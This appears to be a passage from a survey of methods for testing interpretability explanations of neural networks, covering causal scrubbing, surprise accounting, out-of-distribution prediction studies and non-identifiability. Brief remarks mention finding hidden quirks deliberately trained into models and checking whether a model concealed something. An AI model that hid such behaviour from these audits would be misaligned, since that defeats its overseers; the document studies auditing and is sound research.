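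The team later acknowledged that it should have reported this comparison. It argued that the hypothesis was still informative, because the scrubbed network is also overconfident and rescaling its outputs would reduce its loss. The network's accuracy gives this some support, since it was right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

A low score can also exaggerate an error. The third claim about parentheses is that one head checks each position for a violation, so scrubbing draws a separate input for each of up to 40 positions. A single false alarm can make the network answer "unbalanced". If each draw had a 5% chance of causing a false alarm, 40 draws would cause at least one 87% of the time.

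A few months after publication, one of the authors wrote in the discussion below Redwood Research's post, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." This author would have taken scores around 95% as a sign that the explanations were basically correct, but was unsure how useful an explanation with a lower score would be. In a later review, an author still called the measure the most reasonable one available, but described the main results as negative and said they had led the team to abandon interpretability research. The reviewer recommended judging methods by their practical use instead. Another commenter replied that causal scrubbing had worked fairly well on small networks, and that an explanation of one trained on modular arithmetic had held up.

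### How a false hypothesis can pass

A high score does not prove that a hypothesis is correct either. Causal scrubbing tests only whether the network treats inputs alike when they are equivalent under the hypothesis, so the result depends on which inputs the dataset contains. If a feature has a different value on every input, each input can be swapped only with itself. A hypothesis that matches the whole network to such a feature therefore recovers 100%, even if the feature is as meaningless as a serial number.

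Suppose that a feature has K equally likely values and the dataset has n independent inputs. The chance that a given input has no partner with the same value is

(1 − 1/K)^(n−1)

With 10,000 values and 1,000 inputs, this is 90%, so most swaps cannot happen. With 100,000 inputs, it is less than 0.01%. The same false hypothesis could therefore score well on the small dataset and badly on the large one. More data does not always solve the problem, because some features are too specific. Redwood Research gives the example of a passage with a particular first name at three exact positions and a particular surname at three others, which may occur only once on the web. The researcher would have to construct matching inputs.

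Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two features that are perfectly correlated in the dataset, because they allow exactly the same swaps. Strong correlation can also hide an error. In an early version of the parenthesis hypothesis, two heads checked only for equal numbers of open and close parentheses, not for an open parenthesis at the start. That version scored 88%, and adding the missing check raised the score to 93%. The team noted that they could not have told from the first score alone that anything was missing.

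Other researchers later tested causal scrubbing on artificial graphs whose workings they knew. One graph computed whether 1/x₀ < 1/x₁ for two digits from 1 to 9. The hypothesis that it computed x₀ > x₁ passed perfectly, because the two conditions are equivalent for positive numbers. But when x₀ is −1 and x₁ is 2, only the first holds, so a researcher who relied on the hypothesis for negative numbers would make mistakes.

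Another graph showed how errors can cancel. It read three digits and a fourth number that was either 1 or −1, and its task was to add them up. The graph returned the sum plus 2, so its error was always 2. The false hypothesis was that the fourth number did not matter. Scrubbing replaces this number at random:

- Half of the time it stays the same, and the error is 2.
- A quarter of the time it changes from 1 to −1, and the error is 0.
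- A quarter of the time it changes from −1 to 1, and the error is 4.

The average error was still 2. Shuffled answers gave an average error of 6, so the false hypothesis recovered (6 − 2)/(6 − 2) = 100%. Checking individual inputs would have revealed the problem, because the error changed on half of them.

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* defends the use of averages on the grounds that part of a network's behaviour may be noise, and a hypothesis that explains the network's performance should not have to reproduce that noise on every input. Comparing outputs one by one would still miss some mistakes. In the discussion below the appendix, the authors imagine a network that computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x). A hypothesis that includes only the first term gives the right output on every input but leaves out the other two, which cancel.

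A false hypothesis can even improve the network's performance. The appendix describes a game in which a model is asked to guess a bit that it cannot compute. In easy mode, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard mode, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Saying "I don't know" earns 0 in both modes. The model guesses in easy mode, where it averages 0.5 points, and says "I don't know" in hard mode. If half the rounds are easy, it averages 0.25 points overall.

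Now suppose the hypothesis is that the output represents the model's guess in easy mode and the correct answer in hard mode. When the researcher scrubs a hard round, half of the replacements come from easy rounds in which the model's guess matched the correct answer to the hard one. Each of these earns 10 points, so hard rounds average 5. Easy rounds fall to 0.25, but the overall average rises to about 2.6, more than ten times the model's real score. The score rises because choosing replacements according to the false hypothesis brings in correct answers. In a larger hypothesis, such a gain could hide a loss from omitting something important.

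Similarly, in the parentheses experiment, one version of the hypothesis recovered 77%. When the team made it more specific by drawing several components of the same activation from different inputs, the score rose to 84%. The team concluded that the improvement was not legitimate, because mixing the components had diluted some of the false alarms.

### Activations the network would never produce

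Swapping activations that are each natural by themselves may produce an unnatural combination. The test of the full parenthesis hypothesis combined activations from up to 51 inputs in one run. A low score may therefore reflect how the network reacts to an unnatural combination, even if the hypothesis is right about ordinary inputs. A high score may depend on parts of the network that ordinary inputs never activate.

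*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that several common interventions push activations away from their natural distribution. The paper examined adding the difference between two averages, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping directions that represent a proposed variable.

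Some of these shifts are harmless. A change in a direction that all later layers ignore has no effect on the output. A shift can also be harmless when two quantities usually rise and fall together, but one affects later layers only through its sign. Replacing a large positive value of that quantity with a small positive one may create a combination that never occurs naturally, but the effect on later layers is the same.

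Harmful shifts can make a test succeed for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues construct a layer of three units that receives four numbers and answers "A" if the units' total is positive and "B" otherwise. Each class has two natural inputs. A researcher subtracts the average B input from the average A input and adds the difference to each B input.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
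|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first case (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A, second case (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B, first case (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, second case (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first case, plus difference (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second case, plus difference (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both answers change to "A". In the first case, the change comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input, so the change may not show that the difference represents the class. When the team moved the altered activation to the nearest mixture of natural A inputs, unit 3 became inactive and the answer was no longer "A".

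An unnatural activation can also have an effect that appears only in some contexts. In an extended version of this example, the first altered input still gives "A" when a context value is below 0.75, but gives a third answer, "C", above that. Natural inputs never give "C" when the context value is below 1. A researcher who tested only values below 0.75 would miss the switch to "C".

Grant and colleagues propose a partial remedy for methods that learn which directions to swap. They add a penalty for moving an altered activation away from the average natural activation with the same values of the proposed variables. On artificial data, this reduced a measure of the shift from 0.043 to 0.024, while the share of swaps with the expected effect stayed about the same (98.1% and 97.7%). The learned directions also transferred better to classes left out of the fitting. However, they tested the penalty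 only in simple settings. It also reduces both harmless and harmful shifts, because there is still no reliable way to tell them apart.

### An adversary who adds detail

*Causal scrubbing* suggests in its appendix letting an adversary refine a hypothesis before the researcher trusts its score. The adversary proposes more features that may matter, and the researcher allows a swap only if both the original hypothesis and the addition permit it. If this restriction changes the average a lot, the original hypothesis left out something important.

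This works for the guessing game, where the adversary adds the mode as a feature. Hard rounds can then be swapped only with other hard rounds, and the average falls from 2.6 to its true value of 0.25. It also works for the parentheses, where the adversary can require the components to come from the same input, which returns the score to 77%.

Restricting the swaps does not expose the graph that adds 2 to every sum. No matter how the adversary restricts them, 1 is replaced with −1 as often as −1 is replaced with 1, so the average error is always 2. A stronger adversary, who can choose the replacements instead of leaving them to chance, would expose the mistake by always replacing the fourth number with 1, which raises the average error to 3.

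The appendix lists several unsolved problems. The adversary may want to divide the network in a way that conflicts with the original hypothesis, and the appendix leaves open how to combine the two. The refined hypotheses may also be too complicated for people to understand. Finally, an adversary cannot add anything to a hypothesis that already allows no swaps, so the method needs another way to reward specific explanations. The appendix suggests limiting how much a hypothesis may restrict the swaps.

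### Charging for the length of an explanation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, has proposed a method that penalizes such empty explanations. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) measures an explanation by its total surprise in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

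The first part counts the choices needed to specify the explanation. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour is given the explanation. If the explanation assigns probability p to an outcome, that outcome adds −log₂ p bits to the second part, as in the description lengths that Voita and Titov used for probes.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight true-or-false inputs and always outputs "true". The inputs have 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations. Without an explanation, we would give each output a 50% chance of being "true", so each adds one bit.

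| Explanation | Its own bits | Remaining bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is OR, so it gives "true" 75% of the time | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation shows that one half of the circuit always gives the opposite result to the other, so the final OR gate always receives one "true". The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to describe and saves only slightly more by itself, but it makes the last step possible.

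Memorizing the data brings no advantage with this method, because a table of all 256 outputs would take 256 bits, the same as having no explanation. If a researcher had seen only 20 inputs, having no explanation would take 20 bits and the complete explanation would take 23, so the data would not yet justify it. With 100 inputs, the totals would be 100 and 23 bits.

So far this is mainly a way to compare explanations of small systems. ARC hopes to build general explanations with adjustable settings and fit them by minimizing total surprise while the network trains. According to the overview *Heuristic explanations*, the current goal is to predict properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as sampling would, with a guarantee.

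### Proofs that cover every input

A mathematical proof can remove the generalization gap. According to ARC's description of *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal, Chan and others trained a small network to find the largest of several numbers, then proved lower bounds on its accuracy. Such a bound covers all possible inputs for the task, so no new input could invalidate it.

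The simplest proof runs the network on every input. It gives the exact accuracy but quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible inputs grows. Four numbers from 0 to 63 can form about 17 million sequences, while ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10⁴⁷. At the other extreme, a very short proof establishes that accuracy is at least 0%. Other proofs fall between these extremes and use knowledge of how the network works to cover many inputs at once. A better understanding of the network allows a shorter proof of the same bound, or a higher bound at the same length. Length and bound together therefore measure the quality of an explanation, and a false claim about the network cannot contribute to a valid proof.

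But a proof has to account for every way the parts of the network could interact, including interactions that hardly affect its behaviour. Unless the proof calculates these small effects exactly, it must use their worst-case values, which loosens the bound. In this study, the shorter proofs gave lower bounds. ARC supported the work but considers such guarantees unrealistic for large networks.

ARC prefers what it calls heuristic explanations, which assume that parts of a network are unrelated unless someone has found a connection. In the same way, we might estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although nobody has proved it. For the network that finds the largest number, this approach gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds. But unlike the bounds, these estimates could be wrong if there is a connection that nobody has noticed.

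## Can an explanation predict what a model does on new kinds of input?

Researchers can test an explanation with less work than a proof takes by using it to predict how the network will behave on inputs unlike the extraction set, then running the network to check. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes estimating performance on unfamiliar inputs as critical for safe deployment, but notes that current interpretability methods do not reliably detect failures to generalize.

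### Why new kinds of input are a harder test

Suppose a network is trained to judge whether strings of parentheses nest properly. In its training data, every string either nests properly or has unequal numbers of open and close parentheses. One explanation is that the network compares the two numbers, and another is that it checks the nesting. Both explanations predict the same answer for every string of this type, so no number of held-out strings like these could show which is right. Testing the network on "())(" could, because that string has equal numbers but does not nest properly, so the explanations predict different answers.

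Testing an explanation on new kinds of input can therefore show that it depends on patterns that are real but hold only for some inputs, such as the cues that misled probes for deception or the English wording that one autoencoder feature required.

Philosophers of science distinguish between accommodating evidence, by building a theory to fit it, and predicting evidence that played no part in building the theory. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (Pizzochero and Ratti, 2026) applies this distinction to neural networks. Pizzochero and Ratti trained a network to detect cancer in tissue images from one Dutch hospital. It scored an AUROC of 0.98 on new slides from that hospital and 0.94 on images from another. They count the first result as accommodation, because the new slides contain the same patterns that shaped the network in training. They count the second as partly accommodation and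 partly prediction, because the two hospitals' images share only some patterns.

The argument depends partly on a choice of definition, but it also applies to explanations, because researchers select those too based on patterns in a particular set of inputs.

If a prediction fails on new inputs, the explanation may have been wrong from the start, or it may be right about familiar inputs while the network does something different on the new ones. A successful prediction is evidence only against rival explanations that predicted something else. The explanation's predictions also have to be more accurate than a simple baseline. For example, if a model answers 96% of the new questions correctly, always predicting "correct" will be right 96% of the time without any explanation of how the model works.

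### Simplified models that stop matching the original

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested a common way of studying attention heads. A head computes a vector for the current token, called a query, and compares it with vectors for the available tokens, called keys. It takes most of its information from the tokens whose keys match best. Researchers often simplify the keys and queries with singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of their variation. If the columns of V are the top few directions, the simplified head replaces the match score q·k between a query q and a key k with

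(Vᵀq)·(Vᵀk)

The team trained small two-layer models on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The models had to predict closing brackets that came at least ten positions after the matching opening ones. The team then simplified the second layer's head using directions found on 1,000 training strings, and compared the simplified models with the originals.

Simplified models that kept only four of the 32 dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the originals on strings whose arrangement of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new arrangements, the originals were still almost perfect, but the simplified models often disagreed with them. On strings with deeper nesting than in training, the originals were right about 75% of the time. A simplified version with eight dimensions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Someone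 relying on the simplified models would therefore underestimate how well the originals generalize. The strongest directions distinguish odd depths from even ones, but telling apart depths that differ by two requires finer detail.

Part of this gap would appear even without distribution shift. The strings with familiar arrangements were much shorter than typical training strings. When the team drew fresh strings from the training distribution, nearly all had new arrangements, and the results closely matched those for long strings in the new-arrangement test, so an ordinary held-out test would have exposed this part of the problem. The deeper strings are a clearer case of a new kind of input.

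A simplification can also make a model look better than it is. The team tried a version in which the head attends only to its best match. It was faithful on every test except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate than the original. Someone who ran only the other tests would have had good evidence for the simplification but been wrong about how the model handles deeply nested strings.

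Friedman and colleagues found smaller gaps in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. When they simplified one head at a time, agreement with the original model was consistently lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but there was no clear gap for Java code with deeper nesting. The largest gaps appeared when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. Simplifying one head, which seems to be an induction head, reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in other languages. These figures cover only characters that the original model predicted correctly, so every disagreement is an error by the simplified model, and any cases where it did better are excluded.

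Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplification to more varied data would close some of the gaps. But even in a varied dataset, a direction that matters for generalization may account for little of the variation, and a method that keeps only the directions that account for the most would still discard it.

### Features with a causal role

Researchers can instead choose directions by their effect on the output. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether such directions can predict when Llama 3 8B Instruct will answer correctly. They used five tasks: finding the name that appears only once in a sentence, checking whether a price lies in a range, naming the country a city is in, answering multiple-choice questions, and following an instruction to pretend not to know about Harry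 Potter.

For each task, they took a proposed mechanism from earlier research and located its main variable in the model. In the city task, this variable is the country. They made two changes to each task that should not affect the right answer, such as replacing dollar signs with lira signs or American names with the names of Chinese poets. These changes lowered the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points. Each test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so always predicting "correct" would score no better than guessing.

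Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model reached its answer by the usual route. Suppose it reads a prompt about Kyoto in an unfamiliar format and answers "Japan". The method has four steps:

1. Use familiar prompts that the model answers correctly to find the directions that carry the country. A training procedure adjusts the directions until swapping them between prompts changes the answer as the mechanism implies.
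2. Record the model's activation r_new on the Kyoto prompt.
3. Run the model on several familiar prompts about other cities, but replace the country part of each activation r_old with the one from the Kyoto prompt.
4. Count how often the model now answers "Japan". The higher the share, the more likely it is that the original answer was correct.

If the rows of Q are the country directions, at right angles and of length 1, the activation after the swap is

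r = r_old − QᵀQ r_old + QᵀQ r_new

The second method, value probing, takes less compute because it needs no extra runs. A linear classifier learns to distinguish the variable's values, again from familiar prompts with correct answers. The score for a new prompt is the classifier's probability for the most likely value, so an activation that falls between "Japan" and "China" gets a low score.

The researchers compared these methods with the model's confidence (the probability it gives its own output) and with ordinary probes trained to separate right answers from wrong ones. The table shows the average AUROC over the five tasks with familiar prompts and the average over all ten changes. The last column shows the AUROC for one of those changes, the Chinese names.

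| Method | Familiar prompts | Changed prompts | Chinese names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.90 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Value probing | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Probe on causal features | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Probe on the prompt's last token | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Probe on background features | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Confidence | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation transferred best, beating the other methods on eight of the ten changes. Value probing was often weak, even on familiar prompts. Comparing the same kind of probe in different places is the fairest test of whether causal features help. In two of the five tasks, the causal features are at the last token, so only the other three allow this comparison. In those three, the probe on causal features averaged 0.81 on changed prompts, compared with 0.70 for the probe on the last token.

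One test made the city task harder by taking all the worked examples in the prompt from a single country. The model's accuracy fell from 89% with Vietnamese examples to 72% with Surinamese ones. The AUROC of its confidence also fell, from 0.90 to 0.69, while the AUROC of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

Counterfactual simulation has to run the model on the new prompt, so it can flag a doubtful answer but cannot predict one before the model runs. It also depends on knowing the mechanism, and it had no clear advantage on multiple-choice questions, where researchers know little beyond how the model selects an option. The scores in the table also depend on a rule for recognizing the answer in the model's output. A version without this rule averaged 0.81 on changed prompts.

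### A feature can predict a behaviour without causing it

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) show in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* that features a model doesn't use can sometimes reliably signal its behaviour, contrary to what Huang and colleagues argue. Li and colleagues trained 270 small networks on strings of parentheses like those described earlier, where counting and checking the nesting give the same answers. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. On strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but wrong nesting, some followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule.

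The team could often predict which rule a network would follow on new strings from its attention patterns on familiar strings alone. In some networks, an attention head distinguished positions where close parentheses outnumbered open ones from all other positions. Networks with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings.

The team then removed these patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Networks whose heads focused on the violations became worse at applying the nesting rule, as expected. But most of the predictive heads attended to the violations only if the string ended in one. Networks with these heads became better at applying the rule once the patterns were removed, so the heads had been partly suppressing the behaviour they predicted. The ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar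 and new strings were weakly correlated (0.24).

Huang and colleagues compare many inputs to one network, where a feature that plays no part in producing the answer may stop correlating with it when the prompt changes. Li and colleagues compare many networks with similar training, so they can use a by-product of learning the nesting rule to identify the networks that learned it. This lets them predict how a network will handle new inputs before anyone runs them, but it requires a population of comparable networks, which developers of large models rarely have.

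### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

These experiments used tasks that the researchers had chosen because they understood them. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, instead looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary use. Their automated system, CHIVE, works as follows:

1. It runs a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots.
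2. An investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags surprising behaviour.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in different ways to find the cause, running the model 30 times on each edited version.
4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B wrote an explanation of code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the real range is 2 to 11. This mistake appeared in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", so the misleading names seem to have caused it.

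The researchers built a test from the measured effects of the edits, because they did not assume the written explanations were correct. In the test, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the original conversation and predicts whether a given edit would change the behaviour. An edit counts as changing the behaviour if it shifted the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the shift was at most 15 points. The edits without an effect are not easy to spot, because the investigator had thought each of them worth trying.

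Some predictors could also use one of three tools that read Gemma's activations on the original conversation. The first, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The second, a natural-language autoencoder, describes an activation in words. The third lists the active features of a sparse autoencoder with their labels. The table shows AUROC on 1,294 edits.

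| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3 8B, and when the team allowed more tool calls or stopped filtering the edits for quality.

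The tools usually described both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour itself. The predictor could already find both in the conversation, but not the link between them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included this link in only three of the 479 cases where the edit changed the behaviour. Weaker hints of the link appeared in 47% of these cases, but also in 30% of the cases where the edit had no effect.

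The tools did sometimes change Opus's predictions. With the autoencoder's descriptions, Opus predicted no effect more often, so its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits without an effect and fell from 73% to 63% on edits with one. In one case, Gemma had filled in the name of a Twitch channel, "xqc", by copying a default value from elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and this led Opus to predict wrongly that changing the default would make no difference.

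Similar tools had helped investigators in earlier tests on models trained to have a hidden quirk. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this training leaves unusual content in the activations that does not appear in the prompt. An investigator can find the quirk by looking for that content. In ordinary behaviour the cause is usually in the prompt, so nothing stands out in the activations.

The study excluded tools that change the prompt or the activations, because using them would come close to running the experiment that the predictor was supposed to forecast. It also covers only behaviour whose cause a clean edit can isolate. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic uses such tools in its safety reports for harder questions, such as whether a model knew it was concealing something. They say their results neither validate nor rule out this use, but recommend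 treating causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive. They add that most case studies in these reports do not compare the tools with simply reading the conversation.

### Training a model to predict its own behaviour

The team used the same experiments to train two Qwen models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour, then tested them on kinds of prompt absent from the training data. In one test, a user asks whether someone behaved badly and adds their own opinion, and the model is asked whether its verdict would have been different without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3 8B answered yes every time. After training, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it had not. The larger model, Qwen3.5 397B, answered yes in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered, although its AUROC across the tests improved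 substantially.

Both models also improved on conversations from an automated safety-testing tool, where they did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same text, so some knowledge of what influences a model carries over to new situations. However, when the team trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about each other, each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so the improvement is not evidence that the models can inspect their own workings.

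Training models to explain themselves in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations were often specific, confident and wrong. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also judged explanations by whether they helped an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, but found that self-explanations did help. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks may account for the difference, since models in that study explained classifications of data in tables, not odd behaviour in open-ended conversations.

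### Do the results conflict?

| Study | What the explanation had to predict | New inputs | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | The original model's output | New bracket arrangements, deeper nesting, other programming languages | The same simplified model on familiar inputs | Agreement usually fell |
| Huang and colleagues | Whether an answer is correct | Changed wording, languages and symbols | Confidence and probes on other features | Causal features did better |
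| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether an edit changes a behaviour | Edited versions of one prompt | A capable model reading the conversation | Tools gave no advantage |

The results mostly concern different kinds of explanation. Friedman and colleagues kept the directions with the most variation, while Huang and colleagues chose directions by their effect on the answer and checked that effect by intervening. The tools in the CHIVE study describe what is present in the activations but don't test its effects.

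The first two studies are still in some tension. Counterfactual simulation treats a departure from the familiar mechanism as a sign of error. In the bracket experiments, however, the original models were often still correct on new strings where a simplified account of their mechanism failed. If the directions found on familiar prompts were incomplete in the same way, counterfactual simulation would flag correct answers as errors. Its high scores suggest that this was uncommon in the tasks Huang and colleagues tested.

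The studies also differ in how hard their baselines are to beat. A capable model could probably judge many of the answers in the Huang study by reading them, since it is easy to see which name appears only once in a sentence. That study shows that causal features predict errors better than other internal signals do, but not that they reveal anything a careful reader would miss. The CHIVE study did use a capable reader as its baseline, but it gave the predictors no verified mechanism.

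## If an explanation passes on fresh data, is it the right one?

Testing an explanation on fresh inputs can reveal that it fits only the data it was drawn from, but it cannot identify the right explanation when several make the same predictions on all of those inputs, a problem called non-identifiability.

### Two pathways to the same output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes an input X, which is 0 or 1, and copies it to components A and B. It then outputs 1 if either component is 1, so the output always equals X. A researcher looks for a circuit by keeping some of these components and setting the others to zero.

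If the researcher keeps neither component, the output is always 0, which is wrong whenever X is 1. The circuit {A} is always right, because the output then equals A, which equals X. The same is true of {B}, and of {A, B}, which leaves the network as it was. There are only two possible inputs, so the researcher can test both. All three circuits have zero error and zero generalization gap.

Preferring the smallest circuit rules out {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B} tied. Nothing about the network favours either one, because swapping A and B would give the same network.

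The researcher can break the tie by setting A or B by hand. In a circuit that leaves out a component, setting that component has no effect. The table gives the output for X = 0, then for X = 1.

| Intervention | Network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Set A to 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Set B to 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
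| Set B to 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Only {A, B} matches the network in every row. Adding questions can rule out explanations that were correct on all the earlier ones. Removing questions rules out none and may admit more, so when several explanations are correct on every question, a researcher cannot narrow them to one by using fewer questions.

The choice of intervention also matters. Setting only A or only B to 0 does not change the network's output, so someone who switched off one component at a time might conclude that neither matters.

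*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang et al., 2026) describes a similar case in the mouse brain. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, neurons in both hemispheres of a motor area show preparatory activity. When neuroscientists briefly silenced one hemisphere, the activity pattern soon recovered. When they silenced both, it did not recover before the waiting period ended. Apparently each hemisphere could restore the other's activity, which silencing only one would not have established.

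We know the wiring of the two-pathway network, so we can see which interventions to try. In a large network, redundant pathways may operate only in some contexts. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, finding interventions that separate these pathways is an open problem.

### Counting the explanations of small networks

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines how often such ties occur in trained networks, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. The first example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

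In the first of two searches, the team looked for circuits that compute XOR perfectly without the rest of the network, and found 85. For each circuit, they listed the ways to assign every neuron a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that is consistent with its activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such assignments on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

They then started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that might carry the intermediate results. They tested these neurons with interchange interventions, which replace the neurons' activations with those from another input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm implies. They found 159 ways to place the algorithms in the network that passed every such test, including at least one for each algorithm. Interventions that settle the two-pathway case can therefore leave more than one explanation in other cases.

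The paper lists all 24 readings for a circuit from another XOR network, and this circuit shows where some of these numbers come from. One neuron's activation is lowest when both inputs are true, higher when neither is, and highest when exactly one is. The neuron computes either "not both" or "exactly one", depending on where the researcher puts the cut-off between "off" and "on".

Other readings differ only on combinations of values that never occur. In one, a neuron computes "P or Q", where P means "not both inputs are true" and Q means "neither input is true". In another, it copies P. Q is never true when P is false, so the two readings give the same output for every input. The totals therefore include some near-duplicates, although readings with different cut-offs differ on what a neuron represents.

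The interchange test is still informative. For this second network, the team listed 56 formulas for XOR, and only four of them passed.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. These medians leave out networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. Networks that had to learn several logical operations at once had fewer explanations, but the decline levelled off after four operations.

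Exhaustive searches are impossible in large networks, but Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many. Language models may behave differently, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why.

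### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

In a larger network, a variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers train an alignment map to find it. This reversible map, φ, turns a layer's activations into a new list of numbers, some of which are supposed to carry the variable. In an interchange intervention, the researcher replaces only those numbers with the ones from another input, then uses φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into activations. The score is the share of these swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm implies.

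Most researchers use linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without this restriction, some map aligns any algorithm for a task perfectly with any network, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
- Different inputs never produce identical activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
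- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof builds a map that works much like a lookup table. Every input produces distinct activations, so the map can tell the inputs apart. A swap creates a new combination of numbers, which the map can send to unused activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. Enough unused activations are always available, because infinitely many lead to each output. Sutter and colleagues call this "a form of extreme overfitting", and note that the proof does not show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

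They therefore trained maps on Pythia language models performing indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John. The algorithm's one variable records whether the giver is the first or second person named. With a non-linear map, networks with random weights scored 100% on held-out sentences, although they cannot do the task.

Those sentences were new, but the names in them also appeared in the map's training data. When the team used different names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the random network. On the trained network with 410 million parameters, a non-linear map still scored perfectly, and a linear one did reasonably well. The perfect score on the random network was therefore due to overfitting, which the first held-out set was too similar to the training data to reveal.

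Another experiment is stronger evidence of non-identifiability. Let a, b and c be the results of three comparisons. The formulas "(a and b) or (b and c)" and "b and (a or c)" always give the same answer, but have different intermediate steps. The team trained one network to use the first formula's steps and another to use the second's, so they knew the right explanation in each case. At the second layer, linear maps scored almost perfectly for the formula each network had learned, and about 0.75 and 0.65 for the formula it had not learned. Non-linear maps scored almost perfectly for both formulas in both networks.

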